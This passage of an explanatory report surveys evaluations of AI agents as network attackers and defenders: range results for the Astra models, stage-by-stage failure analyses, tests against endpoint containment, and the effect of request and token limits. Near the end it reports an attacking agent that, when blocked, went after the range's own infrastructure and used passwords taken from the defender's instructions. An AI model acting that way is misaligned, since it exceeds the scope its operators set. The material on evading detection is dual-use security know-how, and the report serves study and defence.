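The institute was particularly struck that the models got in by doing what it called "original and experimental security research". When they struggled to break into a protected service, they formed hypotheses about it, designed experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They used their knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. No model had behaved like this in the institute's earlier ranges. In most of the successes that Koyalwar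 saw on web applications, by contrast, the agent recognised a familiar flaw and guessed right.

The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute had expected it to stay difficult for some time. The build time doesn't show how long a skilled human team would need to break in, although some press coverage compared it with the five hours the model took.

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real company

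The network had automatic endpoint protection but no active defender. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, and a typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days. An agent could fail any number of times, and unless the software automatically blocked something, each failure used only time and tokens. The institute acknowledges that the result is therefore no evidence of whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage in a network that someone is monitoring.

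The models also started from a better position than the designers intended. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing hosts first, but a mistake in the range's router let them disguise their connections as internal ones. They could therefore reach protected services and the domain controllers (the servers that manage each domain's accounts) directly, though they still had no credentials. The institute calls this "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold.

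Router mistakes are common in real networks, and finding ones the owner didn't know about is a large part of a penetration tester's job. But as with an insider test, the runs are much better evidence of what a model can do once it is inside than of whether it can get in from outside. The same mistake was open to the models in every run, so their twelve successes don't help predict what would happen without it. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

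The range also lacked some ordinary protections. The institute turned off a group of Windows features because they worked badly on the range's nested virtual machines. One of these features, Credential Guard, isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the system. The systems also had no security patches from September 2026 or later.

The network was small, with no cloud systems, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. Zorz reports that the institute itself considers a network with no cloud services unusual today. It isn't clear whether these conditions made the task easier or harder. A small network is quicker to search, but this one lacked real users, who make mistakes, and old machines, which are often the weakest point.

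In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on its own tests, the security company Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Gaps in Zero Energy's defences may help to explain why the result there was different. Zero Energy was hardened by the standards of test ranges, but it had a router error and a standard Windows defence switched off.

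The institute ran the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably refuse the same task from a member of the public. It might not refuse an approved tester, because OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals to security users whom it vets and monitors. For these users, the Zero Energy figures may be a fairly good guide to what the model would attempt.

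The institute wants readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The testers didn't try to find the models' limit, and a better harness, a larger budget or a human giving directions might have improved the result. That interpretation is reasonable for Zero Energy and networks much like it, but not for companies in general, because a company with a working security team could stop an attack that succeeded here every time.

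### How attacks broke down in earlier tests

Before Zero Energy, most of the research pointed the other way. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, built 12 vulnerable web servers based on real incidents and divided an attack on each into six stages:

1. Collect information about the target.
2. List the weaknesses it might have.
3. Remove those that don't apply.
4. Choose which weakness to attack next.
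5. Write the attack.
6. Revise the attack if it fails.

Fixed tools handled the first stage, so the benchmark tested models on the other five. Human experts wrote reference answers for each stage, which gave 346 tasks. One server had 94 weaknesses and another had 5, so choosing well among them mattered more on some servers than on others.

PentestGPT, the 2023 adviser, completed 31 per cent of the attacks from end to end when automated and 39 per cent when a person carried out the steps. Of two fully autonomous agents, PentestAgent completed 3 per cent and VulnBot 6 per cent. The lowest-scoring stages were choosing the next weakness and writing the attack, which averaged about 0.25 each, compared with 0.41 across all stages, according to He and colleagues.

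These stage scores help locate an agent's weak points, but they can't predict how often it will complete an attack. Multiplying the scores for two stages with a success rate of 0.25 each would limit the whole attack to about 6 per cent, well below 31 per cent. This calculation is wrong because the score for choosing a weakness measures how closely the model's ranking matches an expert's, and an agent can succeed with a choice that the expert would have ranked lower. It can also revise an attack that fails.

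In PentestEval, too, every scenario was a web target rather than a network, and some of the attacks had only two steps. In one of the longer attacks, the agent had to read a file it shouldn't have been able to open, find configuration details there, get a credential from them and then run code on the server. The same models would presumably have done worse if that credential had been for a different machine they had seen 200 turns earlier.

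The evidence on longer attacks comes mostly from a systematic review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, summarised in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026). The reviewers found that agents can handle separate stages of an attack but often lose track of hosts, identities, credentials, sessions and routes between them. They traced most failures in lateral movement to outdated information about the network, such as a password that no longer worked or a route that had closed. Agents also filed correct information under the wrong host or account, which has the same effect.

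A second common failure is accepting plausible output as proof that an action worked, as in many of the false successes that Yu and colleagues found on web flaws. With a single target, this ruins only one result, but in a network it can be worse than a failure the agent recognizes, because the agent plans its next stages around access it doesn't have. Any agents working with it may then rely on the same false result.

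Agents also recover badly from failed actions. They may repeat an action with small changes, or keep an assumption that the failure should have ruled out. Yu and colleagues traced the 291 failed runs in their study through five phases of an attack. Most failed either when the agent had to confirm that the vulnerable page or service was there, or when it had to trigger the flaw. Even the best combination of harness and model solved only half of the tasks in three attempts, although the instructions named the flaw each time. These agents often lacked the skill to carry out a single attack properly, a problem that a perfect record of the network wouldn't have fixed.

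Testing only complete attacks can make it hard to tell which problem matters most. An agent that misidentifies a weakness at the start never gets a fair chance to exploit the right one, so the test can't show whether it could have. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) calls this masking. To isolate the agent's skill at exploitation, it scores reconnaissance and exploitation separately and gives the agent the correct reconnaissance result before exploitation begins. But this also removes the errors that arise in passing from one phase to the next, which the San Bernardino reviewers consider the most important.

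### Ten stages at 90 per cent

An agent that is good at every stage of an attack can still fail most long attacks. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the agent succeeds at each with probability 0.9. If failures are independent and the agent can't repair them, it completes the attack with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To complete nine attacks in ten, it would need a success rate of almost 99 per cent at each stage.

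Recovery changes this a great deal. Let the agent retry each stage once, with the same chance of success as before, but only if it notices that the first attempt failed. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *d* is the share of failures that the agent notices, its chance of getting through a stage becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. Over ten stages, the chance of completing the attack is then:

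| Success on one attempt | No recovery | Notices half of its failures | Notices all of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each stage and notices every failure does much better than one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and notices none. The habit of accepting plausible output as proof is therefore very damaging, because an agent won't retry a stage it thinks it has finished.

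The assumption that the stages are independent is doubtful, and the overall success rate could be higher or lower than 35 per cent. Some runs may start with a good understanding of the network and go well throughout. In the extreme case, the same nine runs out of ten would succeed at every stage, and the overall rate would be 90 per cent. On the other hand, tests of single stages usually give the agent a clean and correct starting point. By the eighth stage of a real attack, its context may be full of old output and wrong guesses, so it could be much less likely to succeed at that stage than when tested on it alone.

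The model also treats the attack as a single chain, so one failed step ends it. This assumption fits PentestEval better than it fits a network. An agent that can't get from the web server to the backup server may be able to go through the print server, and it has time to look for that route when nobody is responding. A ten-stage attack is much easier to complete if each stage has two or three possible routes instead of one.

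### Do these failures still hold?

The older studies didn't test the best current models. PentestEval's nine models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, and Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Most of the studies in the San Bernardino review must also have used models released before the two Astra models. A 31 per cent success rate on attacks against single web servers is hard to reconcile with 23 successes in 23 completed runs on a hardened network, unless the newer models are much better at linking the stages of an attack.

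The calculation above gives a rough idea of the improvement. If Zero Energy takes ten stages and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in 78 per cent of runs, which is the cautious estimate, it would have to get through each stage about 97.5 per cent of the time, counting retries and alternative routes. The published results don't show how much of this came from making fewer mistakes and how much from repairing them. The institute's description of models that tested hypotheses and repaired their own tools suggests that recovery played a large part, as do the long running times. Since the fastest run needed only five hours, the median run probably included many hours of failed attempts from which the model recovered.

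GPT-5.6 Sol is only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, and the two seemed nearly equal on Irregular's isolated network attack tasks, where Sol averaged 94 per cent and Astra 100 per cent. But on Zero Energy, Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. Failures compound over a long attack, which could explain some of this gap. An agent that succeeds at 94 per cent of stages and can't recover from a failure would complete 54 per cent of ten-stage attacks but less than 5 per cent of fifty-stage attacks. Alternatively, the isolated tasks may not have required the kind of original research that Zero Energy did, in which case Sol was stuck at one hard stage and the number of stages hardly mattered. It's difficult to tell which explanation is right without the records of Sol's runs. Either way, scores on the isolated tasks were a bad predictor of what happened in a whole network.

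A weaker model can also gain a lot from a better harness. Markovic reports that Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 multi-host environments, while the strongest alternative reached them in 3. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test on a live network by Booz Allen, a US defence and consulting contractor. At first only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. Harness design seems to matter more in networks than on the XBOW web tasks, at least for models that can't manage the whole attack unaided. This makes sense if the main problem is that models lose track of things, because ordinary software can do that tracking very well.

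Zero Energy is also a single network, and the institute has so far published results on it only for OpenAI's models. Most agents in use run on cheaper models than Astra, and the older failure studies may still describe them well.

Some of the failures could persist even in the Astra models, because the range wasn't designed to reveal them. A run counted as a success if the model recovered one particular password hash. Like the flags in web benchmarks, this measure doesn't count false claims, which would matter to a customer who needs an accurate list of weaknesses.

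The customer also needs the network back in its original state. The San Bernardino reviewers want agents to restore every file, service, permission and policy they change, and evaluators to measure whether they do. They also recommend that an agent keep a record of each credential it finds, with its source, its owner, its expiry date and the hosts where the agent may try it. At Fernhill, such a record could have prevented the mistake with the backup server if it also listed the machine from which the agent had tried the password. It would also help stop the agent from using an employee's password on a system excluded from the test.

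## What changes when endpoint monitoring protects the hosts?

Endpoint monitoring can take away access that an agent already has, which makes a long attack much harder. The best public evidence comes from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026), which tested an autonomous penetration tester against eight hosts running Microsoft's commercial endpoint software. By the headline percentages, the software detected nearly all of the attack but prevented very little of it. However, when alerts from earlier tests piled up, its automatic responses stopped the attacker so early that several tests in a row produced almost no results. There seems to be no comparable public test of the newest models.

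### Recording, blocking and containing

Suppose the agent in Fernhill's office network has taken over a bookkeeper's account. EDR records what the account does and may raise an alert that somebody reads later. The recording doesn't slow the agent down. EDR can also block a single action, such as an attempt to read stored login secrets. The agent then gets an error and can try again or look for another route.

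EDR can also respond to a pattern of activity. If the bookkeeper's account connects to fifteen machines in ten minutes and tries to read secrets on two of them, the software can contain the account, so that other machines refuse its connections, or isolate the host. Either way, the agent loses access to everything it could reach through that account or host, and some of its notes on the network are immediately out of date.

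Containment matters most in a long attack. Suppose EDR blocks 3 per cent of actions at random and does nothing else. In an attack of 400 actions, the agent has to repeat about 12. Suppose instead that each action has a 0.5 per cent chance of triggering a containment that ends the attack. The agent then has an 82 per cent chance (0.995⁴⁰) of getting through 40 actions, but only a 13 per cent chance (0.995⁴⁰⁰) of getting through 400. Real containment depends on accumulated evidence, so the risk per action probably rises as the attack goes on. However, an agent that holds several accounts may be able to continue after losing one.

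EDR set to block every suspicious action would also block administrators, who do many of the same things as attackers. Shen (2025), in *Beyond Evaluation*, studied this problem using the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, public tests that run multi-stage attacks against commercial EDR products. The published results were too coarse to show how good the detections were, so Shen rebuilt the attacks as chains of linked steps and measured how long products took to stop the attacks and whether the alerts connected the steps. An earlier version of this work covered 37 vendors and about 16,400 detection results. As Prinos and Brush summarise it, an alert about one step doesn't give a product enough evidence to act on, so the product needs to connect several steps first.

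Human analysts have a similar problem. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts. Analysts there faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or about 2 to 13, came from real attacks. Microsoft also advises owners to run a new blocking rule in log-only mode for 30 days to see how much legitimate work it would interrupt, so on many networks a rule that could have stopped an agent may only be logging what the agent does.

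### NodeZero against Microsoft Defender

The study tested NodeZero, a commercial product from the security company Horizon3.ai, against Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines EDR with automatic investigation and response. The network was an extended version of Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice lab that *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes as containing many insecure configurations and several possible attacks at once. The extended network had seven Windows hosts and one Linux host across two Active Directory forests. NodeZero started with a user's credentials, and each test took one to two hours.

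Prinos and Brush mainly wanted to evaluate language models as defenders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco each read the results of a test and chose new Defender settings before NodeZero attacked again. The researchers ran this comparison four times, with the two models sharing a baseline test each time, for a total of 20 tests. NodeZero logged about 2,388 events and Defender about 207,000 alerts, or roughly 87 alerts per attacker event and 10,000 per test, far too many for a person to read one by one.

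The four baseline tests, before the models had changed any settings, gave these results:

| Pair | Events | Detected | Prevented | Blocks by automatic containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,790 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 991 |
| 2 | 1,475 | 100% | 0% | 111 |
| 3 | 3,479 | 96.0% | 2.9% | 2 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 95.7% | 3.2% | 71 |

In the first row, Defender detected about 1,770 of the 1,790 events and prevented about 47. Across the baselines and the final test of each trial, detection ranged from 86 to 100 per cent and prevention from 0 to 15 per cent.

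These percentages don't show that Defender noticed 99 per cent of what NodeZero did. An "event" in the table is a record that the researchers made by joining NodeZero's log to Defender's, so it doesn't correspond to one action by the attacker. The third baseline alone has 3,479 events, more than NodeZero logged in all 20 tests. If many of these records exist because Defender logged something, the way they were made partly explains a detection rate near 100 per cent.

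The prevention rate seems to leave out most of what containment stopped. In the first baseline, containment blocked 991 attempts to use other machines, but only 47 events were counted as prevented. In the second, it blocked 111 attempts, but the prevention rate was zero. The researchers' software may have been unable to match these blocks to particular events. The rate is probably best read as the share of events in which Defender visibly stopped an individual action.

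The models' choices don't explain why prevention varied so much. In the second pair, both models finished with the same three protections in blocking mode, but prevention in the final test was 10.3 per cent for one and zero for the other.

Defender was also running below full strength. The models could choose from 26 settings, but a budget limited them to two or three upgrades per round, to imitate how slowly a company can safely introduce new rules. In six of the eight trials, they settled on the same three protections. The researchers had switched off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft can change it at any time, which would have made the tests harder to compare. The lab's machines also couldn't run Credential Guard, a Windows feature that Zero Energy lacked too. A company using more of Defender's protections might block more attacks, but it would also have to deal with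 more false alarms.

### Containment did most of the blocking

Prinos and Brush counted the blocks made by rules that the models had switched on separately from those made by Defender's automatic containment. In the 16 tests after the baselines, the rules logged 51 blocks and automatic containment logged 4,707, or 99 per cent of the total. Reporting only the total would have credited the models with blocks that Defender made by itself.

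The two main rules targeted credential theft and running commands on other machines, while containment acted mostly on lateral movement and data collection. NodeZero attempted credential theft 370 times. The rule against it fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows processes rather than the attacker's tools. The rule against remote commands fired 47 times, compared with 66 attempts, and many of them were on processes that NodeZero had started.

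The count of 4,707 blocks overstates how broadly Defender contained accounts. After Defender contains an account, each further attempt by that account counts as another block, so containing one account can produce hundreds of blocks. In the tests after the baselines, Defender contained essentially one account, that of the user through whom NodeZero had entered. It did not contain the other accounts that NodeZero used, including administrators' accounts. Losing the first account must have greatly reduced NodeZero's access, but it did not end the attack.

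Containment also varied when the settings stayed the same, from 111 containment blocks in the 18 May baseline to 991 in the 20 May baseline. New types of block appeared in the logs between those dates, so Microsoft may have updated the product. Alerts left over from earlier tests may also have raised the hosts' risk scores.

The early trials show how much old alerts can affect later tests. Defender contained the lab's user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts at credential theft and lateral movement. Several consecutive tests produced almost no results. The researchers responded by closing the alerts and incidents, releasing the isolated machines and resetting the risk scores after each test. They also had to release contained users by hand because Defender offered no way to automate it. The full clean-up began only after the second pair of tests, which probably explains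 why the next two baselines had just 2 and 71 containment blocks.

So the published percentages describe Defender after the researchers had cleared at least some of the evidence of earlier attacks. This is a fair test of a first attack that lasts an hour or two. An attacker that stayed for 15 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra in a typical Zero Energy run, would accumulate alerts of its own and could face conditions closer to those in the early trials. But those trials probably overstate the effect of accumulated alerts, because the alerts came from several complete attacks that no security team had dealt with.

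A test with almost no findings is also of limited use to the network's owner. It shows that containment can stop this tester, but not which weaknesses an attacker could exploit without triggering it. An owner who wants to know both should probably pay for two tests, one with automatic response on and one with it off.

### Why the logs undercount blocks

Defender reports a rule's action on a given process at most once an hour, with the time of the first occurrence. If a rule blocks the same process 40 times in that hour, the log shows one block. This spares analysts duplicate alerts but makes the log a poor record of how often the rule worked.

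The hourly limit also makes blocks hard to match with attacks. Neither of the two main rules had a logged block within a minute of a matching NodeZero action, and the median gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. Requiring a match within a minute would give both rules a score of zero, even if one of them had stopped many attacks. The limit doesn't apply to containment blocks, so the comparison of 51 with 4,707 also exaggerates containment's share of the blocking.

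NodeZero's log provided a partial check on Defender's. It recorded 15 cases in which a program reached its target but something prevented it from running. Defender's log showed a block on the same host within five minutes for 13 of these, but not for the other two. Prinos and Brush therefore report that 13 per cent of interventions were missing from Defender's log. With only 15 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent, and the check doesn't cover repeated blocks that Defender merged into one.

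The study covers one laboratory, one EDR product and one attacker. Prinos and Brush both work for Horizon3.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that EDR leaves gaps. They don't explain how much NodeZero relies on a language model, so it's unclear how well the results apply to the agents in the previous two sections. A system that mostly follows fixed procedures might respond to containment differently from one that reasons about each error. Prinos and Brush also count events and blocks rather than hosts taken over, so their results don't show how often NodeZero reached its goal.

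### Automated defenders on test ranges

Defender's containment is part of a commercial product whose workings are secret. Other researchers have used language models as active defenders, whose decisions are easier to inspect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a defending agent. The defending agent could change firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords and isolate hosts. It ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

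The first experiments used two networks from MHBench, an open-source cyber range, with 60 minutes for each attack. With Opus 4.6 on both sides, the attacker took this many flags:

| Defence | Network of 6 hosts | Network of 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

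A defender on a single host made little difference because other machines had the same weakness. The zeros are much less impressive than they look because, on the larger network, the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. A company that did this would stop the attack but also halt its own business. The experiment did not count that harm because it scored defenders only on the flags they protected.

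The other experiments used two professional training ranges, where Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the hosts that the attacker fully controlled:

| Range | Defender | Duration | Hosts taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two linked organisations | None | About 48 h over several sessions | All |
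| Two linked organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender replaced the domain's passwords and blocked more than 6,000 login attempts. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the new domain passwords in its logs. The attacker read them and took over the domain. The defender still made the attack take three times as long, which on a real network would give a human team eight more hours to step in. The attacker also took over 6 hosts instead of 11, but this is weaker evidence that the defender helped, because an earlier attack with no defender had taken only 6 after some workstations crashed.

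The smaller model noticed the attacker on this network in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But the smaller model then failed to replace any passwords and, four hours in, locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many hosts as it had with no defender. Early detection helped very little here because the defender didn't use it to remove the attacker's access.

On the two linked organisations, it's hard to tell how much the Opus 4.6 defender contributed. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker made no progress in the remaining six hours. But the attacker also took nothing when alias2-mini was defending, although that model monitored the wrong part of the network and put its firewall rules on its own machine. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place, provided most of the protection.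 Even without a defender, the attacker had needed several sessions to take over this range, and it controlled only three hosts after the first four hours.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report in their summary that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. This range excludes most of their weaker defensive results, including the 11 of 13 hosts lost when alias2-mini was defending and the 18 to 21 of 30 flags lost when only one host had a defender.

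The defenders had the advantage of knowing the network's layout and holding its administrative passwords, and on the professional ranges they also had a 30-minute head start. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be discreet, which the researchers think made detection look easier than it would be against a more careful attacker. Each defender model had only one run on each range, so luck could account for some of the differences.

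When the attacker was blocked from reaching its targets, it began attacking the range's own infrastructure and the defender's machine. In one run, it found the defender's instructions on a computer that the two agents shared, and used the administrative passwords in them. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines and explicitly ruled the infrastructure out of scope. On a monitored network, an agent whose permitted routes have closed may similarly look for others outside the rules of engagement, so it becomes even more important for the harness to check each action.

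### How fast a defender has to respond

DreadGOAD and Ares, two open-source tools from the security company Dreadnode, test whether defending agents can follow an attack as it happens. DreadGOAD is a modified version of the GOAD lab that can change the network's names, accounts and structure, so that a model can't rely on a published solution. Ares runs a team of attacking agents and a team of defending agents. The defenders read logs, work out what has happened and recommend repairs, but they can't block anything. Ares scores them against a record of what the attackers did.

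In one demonstration, the attackers took control of the first domain in less than seven minutes, even though the system detected 91 per cent of their actions. Some detections arrived after the attack had ended. In early versions, a frontier model could take two or three minutes to answer, so a defender relying on it might have made only two or three decisions before losing the domain. The defenders also tended to stop investigating after finding the first compromised account. After the defenders revised their own instructions and tools over six rounds, their average score on unfamiliar attacks rose from 54 to 72 per cent.

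The Opus 4.6 defender on the professional range took 48 minutes to detect and contain its attacker, which would have been far too slow on DreadGOAD. But DreadGOAD is full of deliberate weaknesses, so an attacker can move through it much faster than through a well-run company network. On a network that takes hours to break into, a slower defender may still have time to help. Automatic containment can protect the network in the first minutes, before a person or a language model is likely to have understood the attack.

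### The newest models

There appears to be no public test of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or the current Claude models against both endpoint detection and response (EDR) and a live responder. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that its ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alerts. It planned new ranges with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added endpoint protection but still had no active defender.

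Some AI systems have got past endpoint products in research settings. On Irregular's isolated evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Astra's average on vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85 to 100 per cent, so the ability to avoid detection may be developing more slowly than the ability to break in.

The fastest Zero Energy run took more than five hours, so a defender that needed 48 minutes to detect and contain an attacker would have had plenty of time if it noticed the attack as early as the Opus 4.6 defender did. But that defender faced a noisy attacker. The Astra models might be harder to detect and might recover better after losing an account.

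## How do limits on requests, time and tokens affect success?

Many targets are protected by a limit on how often a visitor can try something. The agent's operator also limits how much text the model can process, how much it can spend and how long it can run. Raising the operator's limits has usually raised success rates on security tasks. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. Researchers know much less about the effect of the target's limits, because few studies count the requests an agent sends.

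### Limits set by the target and by the operator

A *rate limit* caps the number of requests in a given period, so an agent can still try everything but takes longer. A *lockout* closes an account after several wrong passwords, and it also shuts out the employee who owns the account. A web application firewall may refuse a single suspicious request or block everything from the agent's address. A lockout or an address block may end the agent's access to the account or site it was testing.

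The agent also has to notice when it hits a limit. According to *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), one skill an agent needs when it tests logins is reading error messages that point to rate limiting or lockout. Suppose Fernhill's login page locks an account after five wrong passwords but keeps showing the same "login failed" message. If the right password is sixth on the agent's list, the agent will wrongly rule it out.

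The operator's limits don't change how the target behaves, so the operator can always rerun the agent with higher limits. Running without any limit can waste hours. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a scan that normally finished within an hour but once ran for six because nobody had given the tool a stopping condition.

A tight token limit favours short scripts that send many requests, because a model can write a script that sends 5,000 requests using few tokens. A tight request limit favours careful reasoning about which request to send next, which can take 50,000 tokens for a single request.

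Two models that cost about the same can perform very differently against a target that limits requests. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a range of models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks, mostly with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94 per cent at $1.16 per solved task, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, solved 86 per cent at $1.45. But DeepSeek averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, against 21 for GPT-5.5. Some of these calls only ran programs on the agent's own machine, so they don't measure requests to the target. Still, if a target allowed only a few dozen actions, the two models would probably differ far more in success than they do in cost.

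### Six thousand requests at 30 a minute

Engineers at Volkswagen ran into rate limits when they tried out EvoMaster, a program that tests web interfaces by sending them large numbers of generated requests. Their test environment copied the company's production settings, including its protection against floods of traffic. As Arcuri, Poth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry*, a target with such protection may stop replying. EvoMaster therefore lets users limit the number of requests per minute. A limit of 30 allows 1,800 requests an hour, compared with 720,000 without a limit if each request takes 5 milliseconds.

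Suppose an agent is looking for a hidden page at Fernhill and has a list of 6,000 possible names. At 30 requests a minute, trying them all takes 200 minutes. If the operator allows only ten minutes, the agent can try 300 names, which gives it a 5 per cent chance of finding the page if each name on the list is equally likely to be the right one.

The agent can't send requests any faster, but it can choose them better. The names of Fernhill's other pages might show how its developers name things. If the model can use this to pick 300 names that have a 50 per cent chance of including the right one, its chance of success is ten times higher with the same number of requests. Requests that rule out many candidates at once are better still. If each response halved the remaining candidates, the agent could single out one of 6,000 with 13 requests in 26 seconds, because 2¹³ is 8,192. Some flaws need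 no search, such as the one in Fernhill's order pages, which the agent exposed with a single request from the second account.

An agent that runs its model before every request may be too slow to reach the rate limit. If each turn takes ten seconds and includes one request, the agent sends only six a minute. The limit matters when the agent uses a script to send requests, as it usually does for blind SQL injection or for guessing names. Rate limits should therefore hinder better models less than weaker ones that rely on trying everything, although there seems to be no published test of this.

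### Studies that fix a request budget

Few studies give AI agents a fixed number of requests. *VAST* (2026) describes a set-up in which agents can reach the target only through a web request tool, and the harness can stop a run once the agent has used up its requests. Ten copies of a request sent at once count as ten. A request that the harness rejects also counts, even though it never reaches the target, but a calculation on the agent's own side does not. Another study might count differently, so a limit of 300 requests may not be the same in two papers.

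Research on ordinary testing programs uses request budgets more often. *RESTberus* (2026) gave each of six tools 10,000 requests per run, instead of a time limit, so that faster tools would have no advantage. The number of distinct failures found reached 95 per cent of its 10,000-request total within 6,000 requests. At 30 requests a minute, the first 6,000 would take 200 minutes, and finding the remaining 5 per cent would take up to another 133 minutes. The figures don't show how much a longer run would have found. The tools also weren't language-model agents, which might find the easy failures sooner or give up earlier.

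Defenders can also exploit a limited budget by making the agent use it up. *AgentSnare* (2026) models a web agent with a fixed number of tool calls and a defender who plants decoys in the application. Each call the agent uses on a decoy leaves one fewer for the real weakness.

### AWE's ten-minute limit

Jaswal and Baghel designed *AWE* to spend at most ten minutes on each *endpoint*, a single address in the application that accepts input. They chose this limit because of rate limits, the risk of detection and model fees. In their tests on the XBOW benchmark, *AWE* had ten minutes for each task as a whole.

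AWE tests how an application handles input before attacking it. For cross-site scripting, it first sends harmless marker text to see where the input reappears on the page, then checks what the application filters out. It then asks the model for an attack that suits both findings. It also records failed attempts to avoid repeating them. In separate tests on a practice application, AWE with Claude Sonnet 4 needed 10 to 40 attempts to succeed. GPT-4o needed about 20 per cent more and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly 40 per cent more. If each attempt took one request, 40 attempts would take 80 seconds at 30 requests a minute.

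The comparison with MAPTA, the more general web agent, shows what AWE gained and lost:

| | AWE | MAPTA |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
| Tasks solved | 54 of 104 | 80 of 104 |
| Cross-site scripting tasks solved | 20 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Template injection tasks solved | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Command injection tasks solved | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Median time to solve a task | 36 seconds | 156 seconds |
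| Tokens for the whole benchmark | 1.12 million | 54.87 million |
| Model fees | $7.73 | $21.38 |

AWE used 98 per cent fewer tokens but saved only 64 per cent of the money. The models' prices differ, and most of MAPTA's tokens were probably old context that the model reread, which providers sell at a discount. Per solved task, AWE cost 14 cents and MAPTA 27. (Jaswal and Baghel print 11 cents for AWE, but $7.73 divided by 54 is 14.)

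A longer time limit probably wouldn't have helped AWE much. Half of its successes took 36 seconds or less. Jaswal and Baghel attribute a third of its 50 failures to types of vulnerability it isn't designed to find, and another quarter to attacks with several dependent steps, which it can't plan.

These results also don't show how AWE would perform under a request budget, because Jaswal and Baghel report time and tokens but not requests. The benchmark's applications have no rate limiter like the one at Volkswagen. At 5 milliseconds each, a script could send 120,000 requests in ten minutes, 400 times as many as the Fernhill example allows. If the limit is per endpoint, the total also depends on the number of endpoints. On a shop with 40 endpoints, an agent sending 30 requests a minute could send 12,000 over nearly seven hours without breaking the rule.

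### Token budgets of 50 million

Evaluators used to give agents fairly small token budgets because larger ones rarely changed the results. Older models would lose track of the task or get stuck, then spend the extra tokens without progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that the models released around November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

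AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its private security tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own private tasks. Both condensed the agent's context as it filled up. Older and newer models both did better with higher limits, but the newer ones gained more. Agents could not solve about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks within 10 million tokens but solved them within 50 million.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

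The cost of a single attempt is still modest. At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to about $20, with a few hard tasks approaching $100. But an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each, so the total can be large. AISI also warns that it had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

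### Whether success levels off

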